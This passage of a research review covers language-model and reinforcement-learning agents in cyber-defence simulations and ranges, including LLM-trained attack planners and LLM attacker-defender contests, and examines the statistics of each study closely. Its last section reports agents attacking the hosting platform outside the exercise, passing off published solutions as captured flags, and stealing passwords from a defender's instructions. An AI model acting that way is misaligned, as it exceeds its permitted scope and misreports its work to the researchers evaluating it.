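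The language model has a memory of earlier steps and receives the two most useful records each time it acts. A separate check monitors for signs that the model is stuck, such as the same action repeated over three steps, or five steps without any increase in reward. When it detects one, it removes the suspect actions from the list of choices and requests more suggestions.

The advisers were trained with PPO and two other algorithms, A3C and DQN. A "cursor" decides when the language model hears from them. It keeps an independence value, and the model receives suggestions while this value is below 0.6. The value changes at each step:

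ind_t = ind_(t−1) + (f_t − f_(t−1)) + s · min(0.3 · ind_(t−1), r_(t−1) − r_(t−2) − 0.3)

Here f_t = 1/(1 + e^(−0.0135t)) rises slowly, adding about 0.29 over a full game, so the model tends to become more independent with time. The last term depends on the change in reward r, and its sign s is +1 while the model takes advice and −1 while it acts alone. Yan and colleagues say that the model should become more independent when it gains reward without advice. Their formula does the opposite, possibly because of a misprinted sign. When s is −1, a large gain lowers the value and sends the model back to its advisers.

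As an attacker, the PPO agent quickly targeted the most valuable machines but then got stuck repeating one action. The language model spread across the network more slowly, but by about step 53 it was earning more reward per step than PPO. The language model with PPO as its only adviser did better than either alone throughout the game.

The attacker did worse with all three advisers than with PPO alone. SecurityBot ranked suggestions by each adviser's own confidence, and DQN, which played poorly, had the highest confidence. DQN supplied about 76% of the suggestions, but the language model accepted only 5% of them, compared with 35% of PPO's.

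The results were less clear for defence. The language model alone beat PPO, and advice from PPO helped only slightly. The defender did best on average with all three advisers, but its results varied widely between games. It accepted fewer than 5% of their suggestions, so the advice is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The improvement could be due to chance, since there were only five games per condition.

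Yan and colleagues did not try to build strong reinforcement-learning agents. They used default settings and trained against the simplest scripted opponents, so SecurityBot outperformed only a weak version of PPO. The check for repeated actions may also explain part of SecurityBot's lead. PPO got stuck repeating actions, which this check prevents. In NetSecGame, a rule against repetition greatly improved even random play. PPO could have used such a rule without a language model, but Yan and colleagues did not test this.

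### Language models that guide a defender's training

A language model can also help train a defender without being part of the finished agent, which then runs as fast as an ordinary trained policy. This help could make the defender learn faster, perform better after training, or both.

#### Faster learning in CAGE 2

Tholl and colleagues found a large effect on learning speed in their 2025 study, which used a modified version of CAGE 2. Their teacher was the cybersecurity model Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B. It influenced a PPO defender in two ways. When the defender chose an action, an adjustable mask reduced the probability of everything except the teacher's recommendation. The training loss also included a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher:

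L = σ · L_PPO + (1 − σ) · L_teacher, where L_teacher = −log π(a_teacher | s)

The penalty is small when the defender's policy π gives the recommended action a high probability. The full loss also has a term that encourages exploration. Both forms of guidance began to weaken after episode 32 and ended at episode 64, when σ reached 1. Training then continued with PPO alone up to episode 10,000.

At first, this made the defender too certain. After 80 episodes of learning only from the teacher, it gave a single action a probability of 99.96%, while a defender trained independently for 10,000 episodes gave its most likely action 55%. A policy that certain rarely tries other actions, which makes further learning difficult. Tholl and colleagues therefore changed the teacher's advice from one action to a set of probabilities. They calculated a value for every combination of action and host by multiplying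 the probabilities the model gave to the two names as it wrote its answer.

With this version, the defender started with an average reward of about 55, compared with about 25 for PPO alone. When the teacher's guidance ended, the defender's average reward was about 68, compared with 59 for the version that received single recommendations. It reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner than PPO alone, but PPO caught up at around episode 4,800, and the two finished with about the same performance.

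Some of the teacher's advice also came from the researchers. The model kept favouring hosts with "enterprise" in their names over the more important operational server, even when instructed otherwise. Tholl and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "host8" and "action2", and defined each action. The model then favoured whichever hosts came first in the prompt, so they listed the hosts in order of priority. They also added the distance from many hosts to the operational server. A short script could follow the same priorities, and using one as the teacher would show how much the language model added.

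Each response from the language model took about 3.7 seconds, thousands of times longer than a PPO decision. The delay matters less when the guidance lasts for only 64 of 10,000 episodes.

#### A possible gain in the final score

*Ask the Expert*, by Martinez and colleagues, uses a language model much more sparingly. PPO always chooses its own actions. Once every ten training batches, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite receives a selection of recent moments when an intrusion spread to a new host, and it recommends an action for each host. PPO then earns a bonus of up to 0.01 points if it takes a recommended action when that host is newly compromised. Related actions earn smaller bonuses, and old advice expires.

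Martinez and colleagues tested this in the first two CAGE challenges against two scripted attackers, one that heads straight for the operational server and one that sweeps through each subnet first. The table compares average rewards early in training (at step 50,000 in the first row and step 100,000 in the others) with those after 300,000 steps.

| Game and attacker | PPO, early | With guidance, early | PPO, final | With guidance, final |
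|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct | −122.9 | −86.7 | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, sweeping | −36.8 | −27.9 | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, direct | −89.7 | −61.3 | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, sweeping | −139.9 | −98.8 | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The guided defender learned faster and finished ahead in all four settings, but its final lead was less than four points in three of them. Some of that lead may reflect faster learning, because training lasted 300,000 steps, which is only 3,000 episodes. In Tholl and colleagues' study, PPO alone needed about 4,800 episodes to catch up, although the two studies used different versions of the game. Longer training would show whether the lead lasts.

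The guided defender also beat potential-based reward shaping, an established way to speed up training without a language model. Shaping adds λ[γΦ(o′) − Φ(o)] to the reward, where Φ is higher when the network looks safer, so the defender earns extra reward for moving from a dangerous observation o to a safer one o′. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the method in *Ask the Expert* used a breakdown of the reward to identify compromised hosts, while the shaping method relied on the defender's ordinary observations.

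The language model's advice may not have caused the improvement. On the stated schedule, the program consults the model only about 13 times in a full training run. If the model's latest answer doesn't mention a newly compromised host, the program gives Restore the full bonus on that host without any advice. Martinez and colleagues did not test a version that rewarded Restore in this way and never consulted a language model. Such a version might produce much of the same gain, especially because Restore is the only action certain to remove an intruder.

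#### Language models that write the reward

A language model can have more influence if it writes the reward. This makes evaluation harder, because a defender can score highly on a generous reward without defending the network any better. According to Rice and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to write the reward for hierarchical agents in CAGE 4 in 2025, and reported their results using that reward instead of the official one. Their results therefore can't show whether the language model helped the agents learn faster or reach a better final score on the official reward.

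Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, avoided this problem by counting the steps until the attacker's first impact. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to revise the reward for a PPO defender that places decoys in a 15-host Cyberwheel network. The original reward, based on expert advice, deducted 20 points for placing a decoy. Claude's first "proactive" version added 20 points instead, its second deducted five, and both penalised doing nothing.

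Claude also wrote "stealthy" and "aggressive" versions of the attacker's reward, which change how many points the defender loses at each stage of an attack. The table gives the number of steps that the attacker's first impact took longer than in 95% of episodes, so higher is better for the defender:

| Defender's reward | Original attacker reward | "Stealthy" | "Aggressive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15 | 13 | 10 |
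| First proactive version | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Second proactive version | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend using the expert version against the original attacker and switching to the second proactive version against a stealthy or aggressive one. But the attacker was a script that ignored its reward, and they confirm that its behaviour hardly changed. Their table in effect compares nine defenders against the same attacker, so it can't show which defender suits which opponent.

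The best of the nine defenders was trained on a reward written by Claude, and it delayed the attacker three steps longer than the defender trained entirely on the expert reward. This is weak evidence of a better final policy, because each defender played only 50 evaluation episodes and each figure therefore depends on the two or three episodes in which the attacker succeeded fastest. Mukherjee and colleagues also published no comparison of learning speed on a common scale.

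## Language models that write the attacker's program before the game

A language model can also write a program that plays the attacker. In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used three language models to write attack programs for CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel, and trained one of the three on the results. These programs play without a language model, whereas Shaikh and colleagues' language-model attackers call theirs throughout the game.

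### Who writes what

The process starts with the log of an earlier game, played by one of twelve scripted attackers in CAGE 4 or one of five in Cyberwheel. A CAGE 4 log averages about 110,000 characters, so ordinary code first shortens it, keeping every successful exploit, escalation and impact and a random sample of scans and failed attempts. A frozen model with 14 billion parameters then summarises the shortened log.

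The planner, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, reads the summary and proposes a strategy for an entire game. The coder, a third model that is also frozen, turns the strategy into Python. If the program crashes in a quick test, the coder receives the error message and tries again, up to three times.

The program is only part of the attacker. In CAGE 4, it replaces three functions of the default script: the table of action probabilities, the list of priorities for choosing a host, and the function that processes new observations. The script still keeps track of hosts and fills in the details of each command. *Red Overview*, a page of the official CAGE Challenge documentation, already offers a template for new attackers that contains the first two functions. In Cyberwheel, the program replaces only the rule for choosing the next target.

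The programs can be very simple. In a CAGE 4 example from Masukawa and colleagues, the new code is a list of eight weights: 10 for each state in which red only knows of or has scanned a host, 20 for each state with user access, and 30 for each state with root access. The weights add up to 140, although CAGE Challenge specifies a total of 100. The default script instead picks among its known hosts at random. In a Cyberwheel example, the program abandons a host after repeated failures because the host may be a decoy.

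### From 500 decisions to one

An attacker trained step by step makes up to 500 decisions in a CAGE 4 game. When the defender loses points at step 300, the training algorithm has to work out which earlier decisions deserve the credit. Trident's planner makes one decision, the strategy, and receives one reward when the game is over. Decision theorists call this a contextual bandit. The planner receives a context C (the summary), chooses a program c, and collects a reward R(c), and its choice has no effect on which context comes next. Training looks for the planner π that maximises

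J(π) = E[ R(c) ], with c drawn from π(· | C)

The program makes the hundreds of decisions within the game. This is simpler, but a whole game yields only one number for training, and the planner can't intervene when something goes wrong during play.

The reward is calculated from the game's log, not from the defender's score. In CAGE 4, the attacker earns 0.3 points each time it gains root, 0.2 for each impact, 0.1 for user access and 0.05 for a scan, plus a small bonus for efficiency. It loses 0.1 for a failed exploit and 0.05 for an invalid action. A program that still crashes after its repairs receives −5, and each attempt to read information hidden from the attacker, such as which hosts are decoys, loses 10 points. Gaining root earns more than impact, and the published list has no reward for degrading services. Even so, the reward tracks the damage closely. Its correlation with the defender's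 score is between −0.87 and −0.94 across the CAGE 4 defenders.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each summary, the planner writes eight strategies, and each resulting program plays a game. The advantage of program i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the eight rewards are 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the best program has an advantage of (9 − 5)/2 = 2, the worst has −1.5, and the two programs that earned 5 have zero. GRPO then makes the planner more likely to produce the strategies with positive advantages and less likely to produce the others. It clips each change in the same way as PPO, and a penalty keeps the planner close to the original model. The group's mean does the job of PPO's critic, so there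 is no second network to train.

The same example shows why the coder gets several attempts. If the worst program crashes and earns −5 instead of 2, the standard deviation almost doubles to 3.8. The best program's advantage drops from 2 to about 1.3, and the programs that earned 4 and 5 end up close to zero or slightly above it. One coding error can thus make seven working strategies harder to tell apart. When Masukawa and colleagues allowed the coder only one attempt, three training runs against H-MARL Expert brought its score down to −646, −741 and −1,358. With three attempts, all three runs ended between −843 and −856. Letting the coder repair its programs made training much more consistent, but the run that reached −1,358 without repairs shows that the standard setup had not found the strongest attack.

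### Scores against five defenders

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each of five frozen defenders. Four of the defenders play CAGE 4. The researchers retrained the first, KEEP, from its public code and used the released weights of the second, H-MARL Expert. The third, labelled HMARL4, is another version of H-MARL, and the fourth, MARL, is a team of five ordinary PPO agents that learned from their own observations. The fifth defender plays in Cyberwheel and is a PPO agent that places decoys in a network of 15 hosts.

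Training against each CAGE 4 defender took 150 rounds with two summaries and eight programs per round, or 2,400 games. The PPO attacker used for comparison trained for four million steps, equivalent to 8,000 full games. The other comparisons kept the summariser and coder but replaced the planner with GPT-4o, the same seven-billion-parameter model without training, or that untrained model instructed to reason step by step.

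These are the defenders' average scores over three runs, with 500 games per run in CAGE 4 and 188 in Cyberwheel. Lower scores mean a more damaging attack.

| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | HMARL4 | MARL | Cyberwheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| Untrained 7B planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
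| Untrained 7B planner, step-by-step prompt | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 1,729 |
| PPO attacker | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
| Trained 7B planner | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |

The trained planner did by far the most damage to every CAGE 4 defender. Its lead over the untrained planners is probably larger than the table shows, because its averages include programs that failed to run and theirs do not.

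The table is weak evidence about whether a larger model helps. The small untrained planner beat GPT-4o against all four CAGE 4 defenders. Masukawa and colleagues attribute this to their prompts, which they developed over many revisions for the smaller model. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and they tested no newer model. Telling the small planner to reason step by step made it worse in CAGE 4, most of all against H-MARL Expert, and somewhat better in Cyberwheel.

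In Cyberwheel, the PPO attacker did slightly better than the trained planner. The defender earns points when the attacker falls for decoys, so any attacker that avoids them will bring the score close to zero, whether or not it harms real servers. Trident's reward initially had no penalty for touching decoys, so the attacker earned points by attacking them, the defender earned points for fooling it, and both scores rose together. Deducting 0.5 points per decoy ended this.

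### How the average reaches 628%

Masukawa and colleagues summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average fall of 628% in the defenders' reward. For each defender, they divide the extra points lost to the trained planner by the points lost to the default script. KEEP lost 2,084 points instead of 202, an increase of 1,881 points (before rounding), or 930%. The figures for the other three are 541%, 138% and 903%, and

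(930 + 541 + 138 + 903) / 4 = 628

CAGE 4 scores start at zero and go down, so a score can fall by more than 100% without the defenders having become useless. Rice and colleagues report that a blue team that does nothing scores about −6,600 even against the default script.

The 628% average gives most weight to whichever defender did best to begin with. A further loss of 133 points counts as 100% for H-MARL Expert, while HMARL4 has to lose another 941 points to reach the same percentage. Against the trained planner, HMARL4 lost 1,301 extra points and H-MARL Expert only 717, yet H-MARL Expert's percentage increase is about four times as large. Adding up the points lost by all four defenders before dividing gives an increase of 376%, which is smaller but still large.

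HMARL4 also distorts the comparison between attackers. The PPO attacker averages 36% and GPT-4o 49%, but without HMARL4 they are nearly level at 71% and 69%. The PPO attacker did much worse against HMARL4 than the default script did, although it could in principle have learned to imitate that script, so its training probably went wrong. It had no action mask, so when it chose an action that was impossible on the chosen host, it slept for that step and received a small penalty. Shaikh and colleagues measured success differently, but their trained attackers, which disrupted H-MARL Expert's network in most games, are a better indication of what step-by-step reinforcement learning can do.

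### The same attack written by hand

Rice and colleagues designed an attacker by hand in Trident's strategy format, without a language model or search, and ran it against H-MARL Expert. They changed six of the eight rows in the table of probabilities and added a list of priorities for choosing hosts.

When red knows a host's services but has not yet mapped the host's subnet, it now tries an exploit 80% of the time instead of 50%. Once it has user access on such a host, it tries to escalate 90% of the time instead of 50%. Once it has root there, it goes back to discovery 5% of the time instead of 50%, and otherwise chooses impact (55%) or degrade (40%). The priority list for choosing the next host gives 64% of the weight to hosts where red already has root.

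Each defender faced the attackers under the conditions of the study concerned:

| Defender | Default script (Rice) | Hand-written attacker (Rice) | Default script (Trident) | Trained planner (Trident) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 | −133 | −850 |
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 | −202 | −2,084 |

Against H-MARL Expert, the hand-written attacker matched Trident, which was trained over 2,400 games. When Rice and colleagues repeated the evaluation with different random draws, the hand-written attacker's average over six runs was −883, slightly more damaging than Trident's. Against KEEP, it caused about half as much extra damage as Trident.

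The two studies differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Rice and colleagues played 100 games per condition, while Masukawa and colleagues played 500 in each of three runs. Both studies used the same H-MARL Expert weights, but Trident attacked a retrained copy of KEEP, while Rice and colleagues used the released one. The two copies score about the same against the default script but may not be equally robust against a different attacker. Running the hand-written attacker against the retrained copy would show whether they are.

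The hand-written attacker also came after Trident and borrowed its format, so Rice and colleagues could have learned from Trident's published example that prioritizing hosts with root was promising. Their result shows that a person can write an equally damaging strategy in a few lines, but it is weaker evidence that a person would have thought of it without Trident.

### Why going back to the same hosts does so much damage

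Rice and colleagues also tested weaker versions of their attacker against KEEP, which separates the effect of the new probabilities from that of the priority list:

| Attacker | Weight on hosts with root | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Default script | No priority list | −187 |
| New probabilities only | No priority list | −317 |
| New probabilities and priority list | 4% | −325 |
| Same | 16% | −539 |
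| Same | 32% | −773 |
| Same | 48% | −928 |
| Same | 64% | −1,116 |

The new probabilities account for 129 of the 928 extra points. Most of the damage comes from returning to hosts that red already controls. The default script picks its next host at random, so after gaining root on one machine it usually moves to another, which gives the defender time to clean up the first. An attacker that stays can carry out another impact or degrade action every two steps until the defender removes it. KEEP's losses were still growing at 64%, so a higher setting might have brought it closer to Trident.

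Prioritising impact does not by itself make an attacker strong. Castro and colleagues' KEEP team lost about as much to a scripted attacker that prioritises impact as to the others. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight of the hand-written scripts that supplied Trident's training logs. Most of these scripts concentrate on one part of the network, and the rest avoid hosts or actions that have failed before. KEEP scored between −99 and −206 against them. Seven of the eight did less damage than the default script, and the eighth did only slightly more. Changing a script by hand doesn't usually produce a strong attacker, although one specific change did.

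Part of the extra loss would fall on any defender, because an attacker that spends more of its time on disruption does more harm wherever it gets in. The extra loss is therefore only partial evidence for Masukawa and colleagues' conclusion that the trained defenders are brittle. Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule that has access to the true state of the network and restores compromised hosts. It scored −275 against the hand-written attacker, so a defender with access to red's location could have avoided most of what KEEP and H-MARL Expert lost. Neither has that access, so some of their losses may come from missing information rather than a badly learned policy.

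Further training against the hand-written attacker helped KEEP only a little. Rice and colleagues ran this training three times, and the average gains were 26, 72 and 109 points on a loss of more than 1,100. The test is limited because all three runs started from a policy already shaped by the default script, but a defender doesn't seem to lose this weakness as soon as it trains against the attack.

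### How much of this needs a language model

Against H-MARL Expert, the hand-written attacker did as much damage as Trident, so none of that damage requires a language model. The untrained planner closed about 65% of the gap between the default script and the trained planner against H-MARL Expert, but only 16% against KEEP. Most of the damage to KEEP came from training on the outcomes of games, which is reinforcement learning, so Trident's success shouldn't count as a win for language models over reinforcement learning. Trident applies reinforcement learning to whole strategies, while the PPO attacker applies it to single actions.

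The language model could still be a good way to search for strategies, because it starts with sensible ideas and can write rules that no table of probabilities can express. But the space it had to search in CAGE 4 was small. Without the option to withdraw from a host, the default script's table has ten free probabilities, and the priority list adds seven more numbers. A standard numerical optimiser could adjust these 17 numbers over 2,400 games without any information about computer security. Masukawa and colleagues didn't run one, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed beyond trial and error. Such a test would not cover the third function that Trident can rewrite, but neither of its published example programs depends on anything complicated.

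*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment. It evolved CAGE 4 attackers by repeatedly mutating and recombining the best of a population of ten. Some attackers were tables of probabilities like the default script's, and others were short Python programs made of if-statements. The programs scored about ten times as high as the tables. In one version, GPT-3.5 rewrote the programs in place of random mutation. The resulting attackers kept improving but scored lower than those evolved without GPT-3.5.

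GPT-3.5's first rewrites often called functions that did not exist. Adding the rules of the programming format to the prompt fixed much of the syntax, and the rewrites began to make sense once the model was instructed to act as a cybersecurity expert. By then, about 92% of its changes were valid.

This result is a reason not to assume that a language model improves the search, but it is weak evidence about Trident. GPT-3.5 was an old model even in 2025 and received no training on the results. The opponent was a scripted defender, not KEEP or H-MARL Expert, and games lasted only 75 steps. Hemberg and colleagues also didn't test the finished attackers on new games. Running the same evolutionary search against Trident's defenders, with the same 2,400 games and full 500-step episodes, would be a much better comparison.

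## Language models on both sides in networks running real software

On a cyber range, agents type commands on real machines instead of picking from a gym's short list of actions. In Mamun and colleagues' Windows network, many attacks failed because the models made mistakes carrying out sensible plans.

Defenders can also fail in new ways. In CAGE 4, the Restore action always works, but a mistake in a real firewall rule can lock every user out of a network, including the defender. Both sides act at the same time, so if one agent spends ten minutes thinking, the other can act during those ten minutes. Agents also aren't limited to a predefined list of actions, and can do things such as attack the computer that runs the exercise.

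Scoring is also harder, because no simulator calculates a reward. Researchers usually hide a "flag" on each machine, a secret string that proves an attacker got in, and count how many the attacker finds. They need a separate check to tell whether the network still works for its users. They can't directly use a policy trained in a gym, because it can only choose from that gym's actions, and training a new one on a range would take too long. Most tests on real software therefore compare frozen language models with each other, not with reinforcement-learning policies.

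### Contests with one machine per team

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between teams of language-model agents on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for practising hacking. The two teams had identical machines, and each team used one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and a team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

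With two teams per match, there were 46 attempts at each role:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired one and kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Same, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when one repair counted as a successful defence, but not when the services also had to stay up. Balassone and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers. But with 46 teams, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a fairly large one. The two roles also have different standards of success, since a defender can repair one weakness and leave open the one the attacker uses.

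Their match records allow a more direct test of whether repairs kept the opponent out. Attackers got into eight of the 25 machines whose defender had repaired something (32%) and five of the 21 whose defender had not (24%), so repairs had no visible protective effect. This doesn't show that repairs are useless, because some intrusions may have come before the repair, and a machine with obvious weaknesses is easier both to repair and to attack. The result does suggest that the two agents on a machine were often working on separate problems and had little effect on each other.

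Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In ten of the other 11, both teams had the same number of points for flags, so the team with better uptime won. Defenders often broke a service by changing settings that had nothing to do with a weakness. People sometimes stepped in, for example to steer an attacker away from a method that its software couldn't handle, so the agents weren't fully autonomous.

Hack The Box has since discontinued this type of match, so nobody can repeat the experiment. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) offers ten contests of the same kind, in which a team earns 13 points for each round it keeps its services up.

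### Attack and defence across whole networks

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) moved from single machines to whole networks. They argue that ranges without a defender are becoming too easy to be useful tests, and that adding a language-model defender would keep them difficult as models improve.

Their attacker receives an entry point and a goal, but no map of the network or passwords. It then repeatedly observes, plans and runs a command. The researchers first compared three models as attackers with no defender present. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags in a commercial practice network of 15 machines. It also captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks on MHBench, an open-source range, with 60 minutes allowed for each network. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in a two-machine network but at most eight of the 27 in the larger one.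 Alias2-mini, a smaller model that companies can run on their own computers, found one of the 27 flags and none of the 164. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore played the attacker in every test with a defender, while Claude Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini took turns defending.

The researchers tried three placements for the defender on two MHBench networks, one with six hosts and one with 30:

- a single agent on one host that the attacker seemed likely to pass through
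- a separate agent on every host, with no coordination between them
- a single agent with administrator access to all hosts

For the first placement, they tried three different hosts in the larger network. These are the flags the attacker captured:

| Placement | 6 hosts, Claude defends | 6 hosts, alias2-mini defends | 30 hosts, Claude defends | 30 hosts, alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
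| No defender | 6 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| One web server | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| One database server | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| One employee's machine | – | – | 21 | 20 |
| An agent on every host | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent for all hosts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guarding one host did little because the attacker could go around it. The smaller network had a second web server with the same weakness, and the larger one had nine more. In the larger network, the attacker never reached the part containing the database server, with or without a defender.

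A single agent with access to everything did as well as separate agents on every host, and usually cost much less. With Claude defending 30 hosts, the single agent cost $1.31 and the 30 separate agents cost $63.

#### How two saved flags became 40%

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also give each defender a success rate, which is the share of all flags that the attacker failed to capture. When the defender guarded one web server in the larger network, the attacker took 18 of 30 flags, so the rate is

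(30 − 18) / 30 = 40%

But the attacker took only 20 flags when nobody was defending, because it never found the way into the database subnet. By the same formula, an absent defender scores

(30 − 20) / 30 = 33%

Most of the 40% is therefore credit for flags that were never in danger. Of the 20 flags the attacker could take, the defender saved two:

(20 − 18) / 20 = 10%

The correction also lowers the other single-host results. The result for the defender on the database server falls from 33% to zero. The result for Claude on the employee's machine falls from 30% to −5% because the attacker took one more flag than it did without a defender, probably by chance. The six-host results stay the same because the attacker captured every flag there when no defender was present.

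The main claim, that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55%, should also be read with caution. The 55% comes from one of the professional exercises, where the attacker compromised six hosts instead of 11. The range leaves out the single-host placements, where the attacker kept at least two-thirds of its flags, and an exercise in which alias2-mini defended and the attacker again compromised all 11 hosts.

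### What the complete preventions cost

In both MHBench networks, the attacker captured nothing when defenders could reach every host. These defenders had administrator access and didn't have to discover the network, while the attacker started with almost no information. They finished closing off the hosts within 15 minutes. Without defenders, the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The defenders won by preparing the network before the attack got far, so these results are weak evidence of how well they respond to an opponent. Giving the attacker a foothold at the start, as CAGE 4 does, would test whether the defenders can also remove an intruder.

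In the larger network, the defenders blocked incoming traffic by default on every machine, which made every server unreachable even though the prompt told them to keep services running. The defender on the single web server also made it unreachable, by accident, when it locked itself out. This protected the two flags because it cut the attacker off from the server and from one employee's machine behind it.

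Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags but not working services, so a defender could get a perfect score by unplugging the network. In CAGE 4, that defender would lose points every time a user tried to reach a service. In the matches by Balassone and colleagues, more than half of the teams that repaired a weakness had imperfect uptime, which suggests that leaving out working services matters. Some of the MHBench defences might still look good if working services were counted, especially in the smaller network, where it is less clear that users lost access. But readers can't tell from the published results whether a defence succeeded through skill or by shutting the network down.

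A simple scripted defender would have been a useful comparison. Claude and alias2-mini differ greatly as attackers, but as defenders they got identical results wherever they could reach every host. This would be expected if the task needed only a standard list of security settings and the decision to block everything. It also weakens the argument that a language-model defender keeps a range useful as models improve, because a network where every attacker scores zero is no more useful for ranking attackers than one where they all capture everything.

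### Two professional exercises

The researchers then used two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs cyber drills for governments and armed forces. One models a technology company with about 20 hosts, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15. Both networks contain traces of an earlier break-in. The defender received a network map, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system, and it started 30 minutes before the attacker.

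Here a host counts as compromised when the attacker has full control of it:

| Exercise | Defender | Duration | Hosts compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | None, four sessions | About 48 h in total | 16 |
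| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The 16 hosts in the undefended healthcare and government exercise include machines outside the original list of 15.

#### The company network

Claude changed all the passwords in the company's central account system and blocked thousands of login attempts. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded Claude's commands. The attacker got into that system, found one of the new passwords in the records and used it to take over the accounts again. The attacker then used the company's security software to control other machines.

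In this exercise each side's actions affected what the other could do, which rarely happened in the one-machine contests. The defender changed the passwords, which closed the attacker's usual route, but the attacker found a new one that the defender's work had created. No CAGE 4 defender could expose passwords in this way, because the simulator has no logs that contain them.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that Claude tripled the time to compromise and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45%. Both figures compare the defended session with the undefended session in which the attacker did better. In the other undefended session, the attacker took six hosts, the same number as against Claude, partly because some workstations crashed. The 12 hours used in the time comparison are the length of the whole exercise, and the attacker had stolen the passwords for the entire account system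 after about four and a half hours. Claude probably slowed the attack, but one defended session is too little evidence to say by how much.

The attacker did as well against alias2-mini as it did with no defender. The model ran 66 agents in parallel, and they removed malware that Claude had missed from the earlier break-in, but they changed no account passwords. Four hours in, one agent locked the whole team out of the team's own machine.

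#### The healthcare and government network

Claude did much better in the second exercise. Before the attack began, it removed malware left by the earlier intruder and added 17 firewall rules. It noticed the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and had blocked the attacker's address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block but never took over a host.

This looks like an effective response to a live opponent, but it is hard to know how much Claude contributed, because the other defender, alias2-mini, got the same score while doing almost nothing relevant. It put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack. The attacker still got nowhere, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute to the protections already in place, including strong passwords and limits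 on repeated logins.

The protections could be overcome. With no defender present, the attacker took three hosts in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. But it needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the whole network, and the two exercises with a defender each ended in under seven hours, after the attacker had stopped making progress. Because each defender was tested in only one session, it's unclear whether Claude stopped an attack that would have succeeded or faced one that would have failed anyway. The researchers say that results this variable need statistical evaluation, not single runs.

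Later experiments suggest that the network was the main cause. Researchers ran 20 exercises on an enterprise range and a military range from the same company, again with two defender models. The attacker compromised two to 12 hosts in each of the ten enterprise exercises. All ten military exercises ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, whichever model was defending. In eight of the enterprise exercises, the attacker took over the defender's management software, a weakness also seen in the first company exercise.

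#### Who ran the tests

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has nine authors. Six are from Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and three are from CYBER RANGES, which supplied the exercises. All nine declare no competing interests.

The summary of the results overstates how well alias2-mini did. According to the summary, the model detected the attacker ten times as fast as Claude in the company exercise. The published times are about 20 minutes and about two hours, so it was about six times as fast, and it then lost as many hosts as an undefended network. In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics advertises AI that goes from removing malware to full containment within minutes, but only Claude did that in the published exercises. The researchers had written the defender's prompt for Claude and didn't adapt it for alias2-mini, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

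### Behaviour that nobody planned

An agent that is free to invent attacks can also attack systems outside the exercise. When its targets were blocked, the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* sometimes attacked the platform that hosted the range, the management network or the defender's machine. The researchers had to add explicit limits to its prompt.

In the 15-machine practice network, the researchers could verify only 14 of the 27 flags as legitimately captured by a team of Claude agents, the same number that a single agent had captured. The team had appeared to capture 19, the best result of any attacker, but it had found published solutions on the internet.

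In another test, the attacker and defender shared a management computer. The attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to bypass the defences. Judged only by the number of compromised hosts, this would have looked like a strong attack on a weak defender. The researchers put the two on separate machines from then on.

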